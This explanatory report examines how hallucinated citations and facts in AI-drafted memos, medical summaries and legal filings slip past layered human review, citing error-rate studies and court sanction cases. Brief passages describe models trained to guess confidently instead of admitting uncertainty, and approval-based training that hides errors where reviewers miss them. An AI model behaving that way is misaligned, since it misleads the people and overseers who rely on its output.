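# How errors in AI-drafted documents pass through review in courts, firms and government

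## What is a review chain, and why is false AI text hard to spot in one?

A review chain is the sequence of people or systems that a document passes through between its first draft and its final use. In law firms, courts, consultancies, police forces and ministries, a junior person writes the draft, others correct it, and a senior person signs it. The person who signs is the signatory, even if they checked nothing. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, language models have often written some or all of the first draft. These drafts sometimes contain hallucinations, which are statements that read as fact but are false or have no source, such as a reference to a court case that does not exist. Several competent readers in a row can miss a hallucination. Both the way institutions divide up the checking and the way the models work contribute to this.

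### An ordinary chain

A hypothetical county housing department has to decide whether to fit sprinklers in its older blocks of flats. An assistant asks an AI system to draft a memo. One sentence cites a nonexistent 2021 evaluation as evidence that a similar programme elsewhere cut fire injuries by a third, and a footnote gives two authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The assistant tidies the draft, a manager edits it, a director signs it, and the county's finance committee relies on it when approving the funding.

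Each of them reads the memo for something different. The assistant checks whether it answers the question and fits the house template. The manager follows the argument, looks for obvious gaps and softens a paragraph that might annoy the committee. The director checks whether the department can defend the recommendation, and the committee weighs cost against benefit. The committee assumes that the department stands behind its facts, and the director assumes that the manager checked them. The manager assumes that the assistant, who added the footnote, has read the evaluation, but the assistant assumed that the system had a source for it.

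Two simple checks were available, but neither was clearly anyone's job. An existence check tests whether a cited source exists, and here it would have taken a minute with a search engine. A source check means opening the source to see whether it supports what the document claims.

Written procedures often divide the labour in a similar way. Under the US State Department's *Action and Clearance Procedures*, the bureau or office where a letter originates is responsible for the completeness and accuracy of its contents. Other offices with a stake in a proposed action "clear" it by concurring or dissenting, and an "ok" beside an officer's name records the clearance. An officer who already understands an urgent matter well can clear it by telephone, without the full document. Eight clearances on a page therefore mean that eight offices agreed, but those offices may not have checked the facts.

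British government guidance on analysis is stricter. *The AQuA Book* (2025), from the Government Analysis Function, requires an assurer, independent of the analyst, to review the analyst's checks and add any others that seem appropriate. An approver then scrutinises the work of both, and a commissioner accepts the result as fit for purpose. Even then, the people higher up the chain deal more with the record of the checking than with the evidence.

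The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, goes further. Its staff link every sentence of a draft report to the evidence behind it, a step GAO (2019) calls indexing. A "referencer" who did not work on the report then checks each link and passes or fails each sentence. According to GAO (2025), this happens after supervisors and subject experts have finished their own reviews. The agency evidently does not treat a senior reader's approval as a substitute for opening the evidence. No one checks the housing memo against its evidence in this way.

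People inside a chain can also be wrong about what they themselves check. Bernhardt and Cuppan (2012), in *Missed Opportunities in the Review and Revision of Clinical Study Reports*, examined how a drug company reviewed its reports of trial results and found that review brought no demonstrable improvement in their quality. Cuppan's summary of the work, *Why Do Life Science Research Groups Fail to Improve Review Practices?* (McCulley/Cuppan, 2011), adds that most reviewers thought over 80% of their effort went on intellectual content, while the researchers classed nearly 75% of it as attention to numbers, grammar and structure. Very few reviewers had much idea what the others were trying to do. Checking numbers is worthwhile in a trial report, so the finding about effort does not fully apply to a housing memo, but reviewers of such a memo probably also know little about what their colleagues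 check.

### How a model produces a perfect reference to nothing

Developers build a language model by training a program on a large body of text until it is good at predicting how text continues. To answer a request, the program computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The program does not look anything up unless its developers have attached a search tool.

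The program is best at learning patterns, such as spelling and the form of a reference (surnames, year, title, journal, volume number), because its training text is full of examples. But no pattern determines whether a particular evaluation of sprinklers appeared in 2021. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call such details arbitrary facts, with birthdays as their standard example. They prove that a model fitted to the language in this way will get some of these facts wrong even if every sentence in its training text is true.

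Their proof starts with a simpler task, in which the same model only sorts statements into valid and false. A model that sorts badly will also generate badly, because generating a true statement means picking it out from all the candidates, and the false candidates usually outnumber the true one (a person has one birthday and 364 wrong ones). If the false candidates heavily outnumber the true one and the model's probabilities roughly match real frequencies, as they tend to after the first stage of training, the share of false output is at least about twice the share of statements the model would mis-sort. Kalai and Vempala had earlier derived another lower bound, for arbitrary facts, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). After the first stage of training, the model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the proportion of them that occur exactly once in the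 training text. An obscure paper that one author cited once is an example.

Developers then train the model further, partly to stop it doing this. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this effort. Most of them award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has the higher expected score, so tuning a model to do well on these tests teaches it to guess. In one example, three popular models, none of them searching the web, were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They gave three different titles, including "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", and three different years, all plausible but incorrect.

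AI-generated references can be false in several ways. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues took passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. Some answers named no real paper. Others were hybrids, such as a correct first author with invented co-authors, or the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the database number of an orthodontics paper. Walters and Wilder, whose work is reviewed in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), had already found real authors' names attached to made-up titles. One such reference in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) might seem familiar to a specialist: "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2", under a surname and initial that fit a real researcher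 in that field.

Giving a model rules about the form of its citations does not fix this. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) told four models to cite only work from a given span of years. The references almost always had dates within the span, but the share that the researchers could trace to a real paper fell for every model. A reviewer who checked only the dates would have passed nearly all the references.

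Hallucination is not inevitable. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a system could answer from a database and otherwise decline, and two of the models that Topaz and colleagues tested declined a substantial share of the requests. Those tests also excluded web search, which should make wholly invented sources rarer. But search does not guarantee that a real source supports the sentence citing it, so checking that a source exists and checking that it supports the sentence are separate tasks.

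### Why a tidy draft no longer means a careful one

A manager with no time to open footnotes could once judge a draft by its surface. Erratic formatting, a reference without a year or a vague "studies show" suggested that the writer had hurried and that the facts needed checking. This method was crude but had some basis, because good prose took time, and a person who had spent time on the prose had often spent some on the substance. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) says that rough drafts of research manuscripts used to carry similar signals about effort, and that those signals vanish when every manuscript arrives fluent and properly formatted.

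Two studies suggest that polished writing is no longer a reliable sign of care when AI helped produce it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied papers that researchers had posted in three large online archives before peer review. More complex writing went with a better chance of later publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers with no sign of AI help, but with a worse chance among papers with such signs. Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The data are observational and stop in mid-2024, and publication is only a rough measure of quality. Still, *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports a similar pattern in job applications on an online platform. Before AI, applicants who put in more effort produced stronger applications. Among those who used the platform's AI writing tool, more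 effort went with weaker applications, although the average application was stronger than before at every level of effort. Neither study counted factual errors.

The loss is lopsided. A botched reference still deserves suspicion; it is the clean one that has stopped meaning much.

Reviewers also can't rely on recognizing AI text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies and concluded that people in general do not tell AI content from human content reliably better than chance. In some of the studies, evaluators rated the AI documents higher. Even a perfect detector would be of limited use here. Most biomedical papers now show signs of AI assistance, according to *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), so those signs no longer set a paper apart. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209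 health informatics articles, concludes that AI assistance is not simply a marker of lower-quality work.

Training may also make false AI text harder to spot. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training a model for human approval leaves its mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument is about AI-run safety research and is not backed by measurements, but the mechanism does not seem limited to that field.

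### What reviewers catch and what gets away

The invented evaluation in the housing memo is an error of commission, a false statement in the text. If the draft also failed to mention that the older blocks have too little water pressure for sprinklers, that would be an error of omission, something important missing from the text. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, argues that a reviewer can check a false statement against the record, but nothing on the page marks an omission, so the only way to find one is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. That seems slightly too strong, since a manager who knows the buildings may notice from memory that the water pressure is missing. But a manager new to the county could read the same memo closely and find nothing wrong.

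A check's detection rate is the share of the errors present that it finds. Suppose a draft contains ten errors and the manager finds six. The manager's detection rate is 60%, but calculating it requires someone to know about all ten errors, either by planting them beforehand or by checking every statement afterwards. An office that logs only its reviewers' corrections can't calculate the rate, because it knows only about the six errors that were found.

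If nobody finds the other four errors before the committee votes, they are escaped errors, meaning errors still in the document when someone uses it. The escape rate is the share of documents that contain at least one escaped error. If the department sends out 200 memos in a year and ten of them contain escaped errors, its escape rate is 5%, however many errors each of those ten contains.

Neither figure measures how much harm an error does. Williams separates how often a failure occurs, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it in time. A signature alone doesn't establish any of these. Under the model rule that New York judges may adopt, a signature certifies that a review took place, but it doesn't show what share of errors that review catches.

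### Three ways an error can grow

The simplest effect of AI drafting is that more documents contain errors. If AI help lets the housing department write forty memos a month instead of ten, and the same share contain an error that reviewers miss, the committee receives four times as many flawed memos even though no reviewer has become worse. This assumes that the reviewers keep up with four times the reading.

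A single error can spread by copying. Next year another assistant copies the sprinkler sentence and its footnote from the signed memo into a grant application, and a consultant copies it from there. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes the same route in science, where invented references and real ones with corrupted details pass into manuscripts and then into later analyses of who cites whom. Models working from memory seem to contribute little to this copying. Topaz and colleagues' test included passages that had carried a fabricated reference in print, and when the models fabricated one for the same gap, it was generally a different one. (A model with web search might well repeat the old one, but their test could not show this.) A blacklist of known fakes would therefore miss most new ones. Copies can also mislead readers, because someone who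 sees the injury figure in three documents may count three confirmations.

A claim can also gain authority as more senior people repeat it. In the assistant's draft, the injury figure is a chatbot's output. Once the director signs the document, the figure becomes the department's finding, and once the committee's chair has quoted it in public, a junior official who doubts it has to contradict the chair. No evidence supported the figure at any stage. Kusumegi and colleagues predict a related shift in science, where editors and reviewers may rely more on an author's pedigree and institution as good writing stops being informative, but they did not test this. If something similar happens in offices, the committee will give more weight to the director's signature, even though the director never checked the footnote.

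## How often are AI drafts wrong, and what does volume do to a small error rate?

Published error rates for AI-drafted professional text range from about 1% to over 60%. Some of that spread comes from differences in model quality, but much of it comes from what the researchers counted. Some teams count citations and others count whole answers, so equally reliable systems can have very different published error rates.

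### Invented citations in legal drafts

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study, comes closest to measuring what a law firm's reviewers receive. It tested eight versions of ChatGPT on the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked the more than 8,000 case citations they produced. Each version had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist, or if its name belonged to one case and its volume and page number to another. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

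That rise is probably real, since chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.001). But 6.57% is not a general error rate for legal drafting. The requests imitated filings that courts had already flagged for hallucinations, so they may have been harder than everyday work. On the other hand, the test did not count it as an error when a draft cited a real case for something the case does not say. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1.

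The later models put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited over 500 times, while for GPT-4o the median fell as low as 105. A clerk may recognize a landmark case but has to look up an obscure one, so a newer draft can take longer to check even when a smaller share of its citations is false.

Lawyers also made mistakes before AI drafting. Liu and colleagues ran an automated checker over excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and found more than ten citation typos that the lawyers had missed. But a typo is less serious than an invented judgment. The researchers also did not give lawyers the same 92 tasks, so the human error rate on them is unknown.

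Earlier tests gave much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects several:

| Task | Year of study | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarly references on 42 topics (wholly invented ones only) | 2023 | GPT-3.5 55%, GPT-4 18% |
| Questions about federal court cases | 2024 | GPT-4 58%, Llama 2 88% |
| References for systematic reviews in medicine | 2024 | GPT-4 28.6%, Bard 91.4% |

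In Walters and Wilder's 2023 study, 43% of the real references from GPT-3.5 and 24% of those from GPT-4 still had a substantive error, such as a wrong volume or page.

People also still quote a Stanford test of commercial legal research tools, which search a legal database before they answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 17% to 33% from that test. These are shares of answers to legal questions, and one answer can contain many statements, so the error rate per statement may be far lower. The rates are therefore not directly comparable with the 6.57% of citations from GPT-5.1. The test also covered an earlier generation of products.

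### Medical summaries and drug applications

In medicine, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study AI summaries, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The study with the 1.47% figure also found 3.45% omissions. The 1.47% is probably a share of sentences. In that case, if each summary runs to 30 sentences and errors fall independently, a doctor who signs 100 summaries a week will see about 36 that contain a hallucination. If it is instead the share of summaries with a hallucination, the doctor will see one or two. The omission rate needs a different base, because a missing fact is not a sentence in the summary, so the two percentages should not be added.

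Smaller open models can do much worse. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23% to 25% in summaries of operations to remove clots from brain arteries. Of these hallucinations, 45% named the wrong side and another 31% named the wrong vessel as the one reopened. An editor can't spot "left" in place of "right" without checking the original report.

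Most errors may do little damage. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examines GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. Some contained hallucinations, and some left out relevant information. The average error had a low potential for harm, but a low average can still include a few dangerous errors.

Drug applications are a harder test because the source material is so long. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) used a tool built on GPT-4 Turbo to draft summaries of laboratory and animal studies for two applications to begin human trials, which the company Takeda had submitted with human-written summaries in 2021 and 2024. The tool took 3.7 hours for one and 2.6 for the other, compared with an estimated 100 hours each by hand. An experienced regulatory writer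 scored the drafts at 70% and 78% of the maximum. The scores also cover qualities such as brevity and emphasis, so they aren't accuracy rates. Accuracy scored above 89% in every part, but completeness fell to 32% in one toxicology summary. Emphasis scored 7% in the same summary because the drafts described methods at length and gave too little weight to the findings.

The paper reports no critical regulatory errors, which is hard to accept. It defines a critical error as a misstatement or omission likely to change how a regulator interprets the drug's safety, efficacy or compliance. Its two examples are a wrong "no observed adverse effect level" (the highest dose at which a study finds no harm) and the omission of a mandatory analysis of the dose formulation. Yet the drafts omitted the dose-formulation analysis every time, and they assigned no-effect levels to test-tube studies, where such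 levels do not belong. Both errors look critical under the paper's own definition. The expert panel thought no single error would necessarily make an application fail, but only one assessor did the scoring, and Takeda and the tool's maker paid for the study.

The same drafts were three to five times as long as expert-written ones. Padding annoys readers and gives reviewers more statements to check.

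### From one statement to a whole document

A document is free of false statements only if every statement in it is true. Suppose each checkable statement is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the document contains *n* of them. The chance that any one statement is true is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them are is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one error is what remains:

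1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 0.2% of the statements in AI drafts are false, a memo with 40 checkable statements has about a 7.7% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.998^40). An institution that drafts 50,000 such memos a year would send about 3,850 flawed ones into review. The 0.2% rate is only an illustration, and a generous one, since it is about a sixth of the lowest citation error rate that Liu and colleagues measured.

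Longer documents are more likely to contain an error. At the same error rate of 0.2% per statement, a report with 200 statements has a 33% chance of containing at least one. To keep 99% of the 40-statement memos free of errors, only about one statement in 4,000 could be false.

If each request in the Princeton figures produced one document, the documents averaged about 11 citations each. The formula then gives the share of documents of that length that would contain a hallucinated citation as about 13% at GPT-4o's best rate and about 53% at GPT-5.1's rate. A firm whose associates draft this way without searching a database would have to treat a bad citation as normal in a first draft.

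### When errors cluster

Errors tend to cluster rather than occur independently. A drafter who skips one check probably skips others, and a model that is weak on an obscure subject may invent several sources for it. Clustering reduces the number of flawed memos without changing the average number of errors per memo. The 50,000 memos contain two million statements, so at an error rate of 0.2% they contain 4,000 false ones, or 0.08 per memo. If the errors are scattered at random, few memos contain more than one, and about 3,850 memos are flawed. If errors come in batches of five, only 800 memos are flawed, or 1.6%. At the extreme, every statement in 100 memos could be false, with no errors in the rest.

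Mild unevenness in error rates makes little difference to the share of memos that contain an error. If half the memos have an error rate of 0.4% and the other half have no errors, the share drops only from 7.7% to 7.4%. Strong concentration lowers it more. If 5% of the memos are careless, with an error rate of 4%, and the rest are clean, about 80% of the careless memos contain an error, which is 4% of all memos.

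The share of memos with an error does not fall when the risk is uneven within a memo. A memo with 38 statements that carry no risk and two obscure citations that each have a 4% chance of being false still averages 0.2% per statement. Its chance of containing an error is 7.8%, slightly higher than if the risk were spread evenly. Real drafts probably have uneven risk like this. In the 2024 test on federal cases, models hallucinated least about the Supreme Court and most about the district courts.

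Clustering helps a reviewer who finds the first error, because one invented source is a good reason to check the rest. But if the reviewer misses every error, the reader gets a much worse document.

### Why the errors an institution sees can mislead it

A log of corrections contains only the errors that someone caught. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), if *V* outputs each contain an error with probability *p*, and the detection rate is *d*, the institution observes *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*).

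If reviewers detect 60% of the 4,000 false statements, they catch 2,400 and miss 1,600. Suppose the number of memos then doubles while the number of reviewers stays the same, and the detection rate falls to 30% because each memo gets half the time. Reviewers again catch 2,400 false statements, but this time out of 8,000. The correction log has as many entries as it did the year before, although the number of missed errors has risen from 1,600 to 5,600.

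The fall to 30% is an assumption and Naito's model is theoretical, but sudden jumps in volume do happen. Naito notes that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. A more accurate AI model can offset such a jump only if its error rate falls by the same factor as the volume rises.

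### What the court count includes

The best-known count of caught errors is a public database that the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually an invented case. An opponent's allegation alone is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. A decision normally counts once, however many invented cases the filing contained. Many entries record only a warning.

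The database has grown quickly. It held 116 cases from 12 countries in late May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 712 by the end of December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database itself listed 1,522 by late May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the newest figure, 2,334 on 23 November. Some of the early growth came from Charlotin adding older decisions, but courts wrote about 90% of the first 712 decisions in 2025, so most of that year's increase came from new ones.

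The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Lee, a barrister who keeps a similar list for the UK, is less optimistic, and admits in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) to having wrongly expected the technology to have solved the problem by now.

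Part of the fall may reflect decisions that have not yet been counted. The 117 cases cover less than eight weeks, and at that pace the full quarter would bring about 200. Counts for older quarters also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Subtracting the four 2026 figures from the November total leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, more than 200 of those decisions were added after 2025 ended. The third quarter would need another 60 to match the second quarter's current figure.

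The errors may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a February opinion of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which observed that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law. These are harder to discover than a case that does not exist. A falling count could therefore mean fewer errors, or the same number in a form that judges notice less. Liu and colleagues wrote in June that tainted filings were "growing steadily", but their chart plots a running total, which cannot fall.

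### Who gets caught

Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the entries on 12 October 2026 and found 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In the UK list, Lee attributes 64 of 100 entries to self-represented parties and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. That list includes suspected cases, and Lee warns that it can't show which group makes more errors.

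The lawyers are the more interesting group for a study of review chains, because a trained signatory stood behind each filing. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases from the database that involved lawyers or paralegals, with court orders dated from June 2023 to early October 2025. She identified 129 firms and offices, since some cases involved more than one. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%.

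Small practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would account for most of the recorded cases even if every lawyer were equally careful. They may also check less, because they often have fewer people to do it, and Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and limited support. A large firm may also be better placed to withdraw a bad filing before a judge writes about it. To separate these explanations, we would need to know how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files and how many of the bad ones go unnoticed.

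The counts by tool also don't show which tool is most error-prone. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of the 34 cases that named a tool, but it is very widely used, and the other 80 cases named no tool. The database includes cases involving products from the legal publishers Westlaw and LexisNexis, so some of the lawyers in it had used paid specialist tools.

The cases in Pfefferkorn's data are also slightly clustered by lawyer. Five lawyers account for 12 of the 114 cases, and one of them had four within 30 days.

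### A count without a denominator

A bad citation enters the database only if the filer misses it, an opponent or judge notices it, the court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. The count is therefore firm evidence that invented cases get past the people who sign filings, and it is a minimum for how many times this has happened. It can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no errors or how many bad ones went unchallenged.

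Even the number of known decisions varies by source. According to UNC Law Library, Charlotin had recorded 1,058 US cases in early June 2026, while the research services Lexis and Westlaw had attached their own hallucination warnings to 889 and 797.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented US cases involving AI hallucinations with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. Clio concedes that the true rate is almost certainly higher, because the count includes only errors that were caught. The 40 million is also far too large a denominator for measuring how often AI drafts are wrong, because many of those cases will have involved no AI and many never reached the stage of a brief with citations.

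Researchers at Stanford have begun to estimate the share of filings that AI helped to write. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar share for Santa Clara and San Francisco combined, excluding debt collection. These estimates depend heavily on method. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their own estimate using filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI text, so it may miss AI-assisted filings that careful lawyers rewrote.

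A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, tends to cite less case law than a brief, so even a perfect count of AI-drafted complaints would not show how many AI-assisted briefs contain an invented case. To find that out, someone would have to pick briefs at random and look up every citation, including those nobody challenged.

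## Why did senior lawyers miss invented citations?

Court orders and sworn statements show how a few flawed filings passed from one lawyer to the next. Most of the lawyers were experienced, and their firms had rules or training on AI. In the two cases with the fullest record, the colleagues who handled the drafts did not know that an AI tool had supplied some of the citations. They left the checking to someone else, usually someone they had good reason to trust.

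### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a US court filing certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who honestly believes an invented case is real still breaks the rule if a reasonable inquiry would have exposed it.

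The Supreme Court has called a signer's duty to check a filing a "personal, nondelegable responsibility", and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama repeated the phrase in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). A partner can ask an associate to check the citations, but a partner who signs is still responsible for them. State courts can have similar rules. LexBlog's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) describes a Delaware rule that also treats a signature as a certification to the court.

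Rule 11 limits punishment for a breach to what deterrence requires, and it normally makes a firm share responsibility for what its lawyers file. It does not cover motions about discovery, the stage at which the parties demand evidence from each other. *Johnson* involved two such motions, so the court had to use its inherent power to discipline lawyers, which required bad faith or its equivalent.

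### An outline shared between two firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, the firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented the plaintiff. In April 2025 they had to submit a ten-page brief to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence. The lawyers' declarations, attached to Wilner's sanctions order in the records of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), show what each lawyer assumed.

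Trent Copeland of Ellis George, the most senior lawyer on the team, was busy preparing for a trial. He emailed his colleagues an outline without telling them that it drew on two AI legal research tools and Google's Gemini. Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, turned it into a draft. He verified the cases he had found himself, but not those in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and believed that the outline's citations were "already cite checked". Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, made high-level comments and presumed that a citation check would come before filing. Copeland's firm filed the brief, and Copeland assumed that the check had already happened.

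K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using specialist AI tools until they had completed the firm's training. The rule made no difference here, because the AI text arrived by email from a respected colleague at another firm.

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner found the arguments persuasive and discovered the errors when he tried to read the cases. He emailed the lawyers about two citations at around four in the afternoon. By about six they had sent a new version that fixed those two but still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Keech had been confident that the problem went no further. Nobody mentioned AI to Wilner until he demanded a sworn explanation.

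Copeland, Keech and Vahedy then each swore that they had checked every citation. Their lists of corrections were nearly identical, and all three gave page 477 for a passage that Wilner had already found on page 483. The error is trivial, but its repetition suggests that the three checks were not fully independent. Copeland stated in his declaration that he compared his findings with his colleagues'.

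Wilner called the affair a "collective debacle". He struck the briefs, refused the plaintiff's requests for evidence and ordered the two firms, not the plaintiff, to pay State Farm $31,100. He did not penalise any individual lawyer, and he accepted that their apologies were sincere.

### Citations added by a supervisor

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the false citations also came from a senior lawyer, who added them while editing a colleague's draft. The firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. William Cranford drafted two motions in May 2025 and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points of law and added the results without looking them up. He returned his edits to the second motion at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning.

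Cranford read the edits for typing errors and grammar, then signed and filed both motions. He told the court that he did not typically check citations that his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, never read the first motion. He scanned the second and replied within about fifteen minutes. He looked mainly at the facts and the bold headings, because Reeves had already reviewed the document.

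Each motion listed four lawyers. One on the first was an associate whom colleagues had only copied on emails. One on the second was a lawyer Cranford had included by mistake, who knew nothing about the motion. None of the listed lawyers had looked up the citations Reeves added. The prisoner's lawyers checked them and reported five false ones eight days after the first motion and three days after the second.

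Lunsford said that in his group, whoever added a citation was expected to make sure it was accurate. This is reasonable when lawyers take citations from a database or an earlier brief, and it seems to have served the group well. Butler Snow hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases involving these lawyers since April 2023. The reviewers found no other invented cases, and no real cases that were irrelevant to the points they supported. Five false citations against more than 2,400 sound ones is a rate of about 0.2%, low enough that Lunsford would have learned from experience that the custom was safe.

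Judge Anna Manasco was not persuaded, because Lunsford had no procedure for finding out whether anyone had verified the citations and his confidence in Reeves rested on an assumption. She found that the conduct of Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford was tantamount to bad faith. She publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every other pending case.

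### Why legal knowledge did not help

Many of the false citations supported correct statements of law. In *Lacey* the lawyers could offer real cases for most of the same points, and Butler Snow's corrected motions in *Johnson* did the same. A senior lawyer who reads a brief to see whether the argument is sound may therefore find nothing wrong with it, and one who knows the law well may even see the citation as a formality.

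Both firms' lawyers in *Lacey* argued that they had not misstated the law, which Wilner called a weak defence. When Butler Snow made a similar point, Manasco called it "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty. She thought a lighter penalty would encourage lawyers who already felt sure of a conclusion to let AI find the support for it, which is close to what Reeves had done.

### A firm with training, a policy and a second review

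The New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell had stronger written safeguards. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) quotes the firm's account of them. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm tracked who had finished. The firm trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and failing to verify AI output broke firm policy. Wilbur's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (2026) reports that the office manual also required lawyers to check AI-generated citations before sending anything to a court or client. A separate procedure for reviewing citations applied whether or not anyone had used AI.

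On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. The liquidators wanted help under Chapter 15, the part of US bankruptcy law that deals with foreign insolvencies. The motion contained invented and misquoted authorities. Boies Schiller Flexner, which represented the company and related debtors on the other side, noticed the errors and told the firm.

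Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, learned of the problem on Thursday 16 April. He phoned Boies Schiller the next day to thank them and apologise, then wrote to the judge on Saturday. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026) quotes the letter. Dietderich admitted that someone had not followed the firm's AI policy and that the citation review had also failed, missing both the AI errors and others that appeared to be at least partly manual.

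An attached schedule listed roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related documents. They included fixes to wrong page and volume numbers, and to quotations that did not appear in the cases cited. Some only tidied the format of references to human rights reports. The firm then reviewed its other filings in the matter and reported no further errors that it believed came from AI.

Joe Patrice, who wrote the *Above the Law* article, suspects that people edit more lightly when AI is involved. That may be partly right, but it doesn't easily explain the manual errors. A hurried or shallow review would explain both the AI errors and the manual ones, and this was an emergency motion. The schedule lists only the errors that reviewers missed, so it can't be used to tell how many they caught before filing.

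Unlike in *Lacey* and *Johnson*, it is not possible to reconstruct what each lawyer assumed, because press accounts of the letter do not identify the drafter or the reviewers. PYMNTS reports that Dietderich did not name the AI tool. He took personal responsibility for the errors. Reports from that week describe an apology but no penalty from the court.

Earlier in 2026, Boies Schiller's own lawyers apologised to a federal judge in Washington for failing to catch AI errors by a lawyer at another firm on their side, Law360 reports. The two incidents probably involved different people, and they prove little by themselves. Still, lawyers reading an opponent's brief have an incentive to find false citations, and they aren't relying on a colleague's reputation.

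Opposing lawyers cannot always check citations before a ruling. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion asked for some relief *ex parte*, meaning before the court had heard the other side. In *Lacey* both sides filed at the same time and had no right to reply, so Wilner was the only outsider likely to look up the cases before he ruled.

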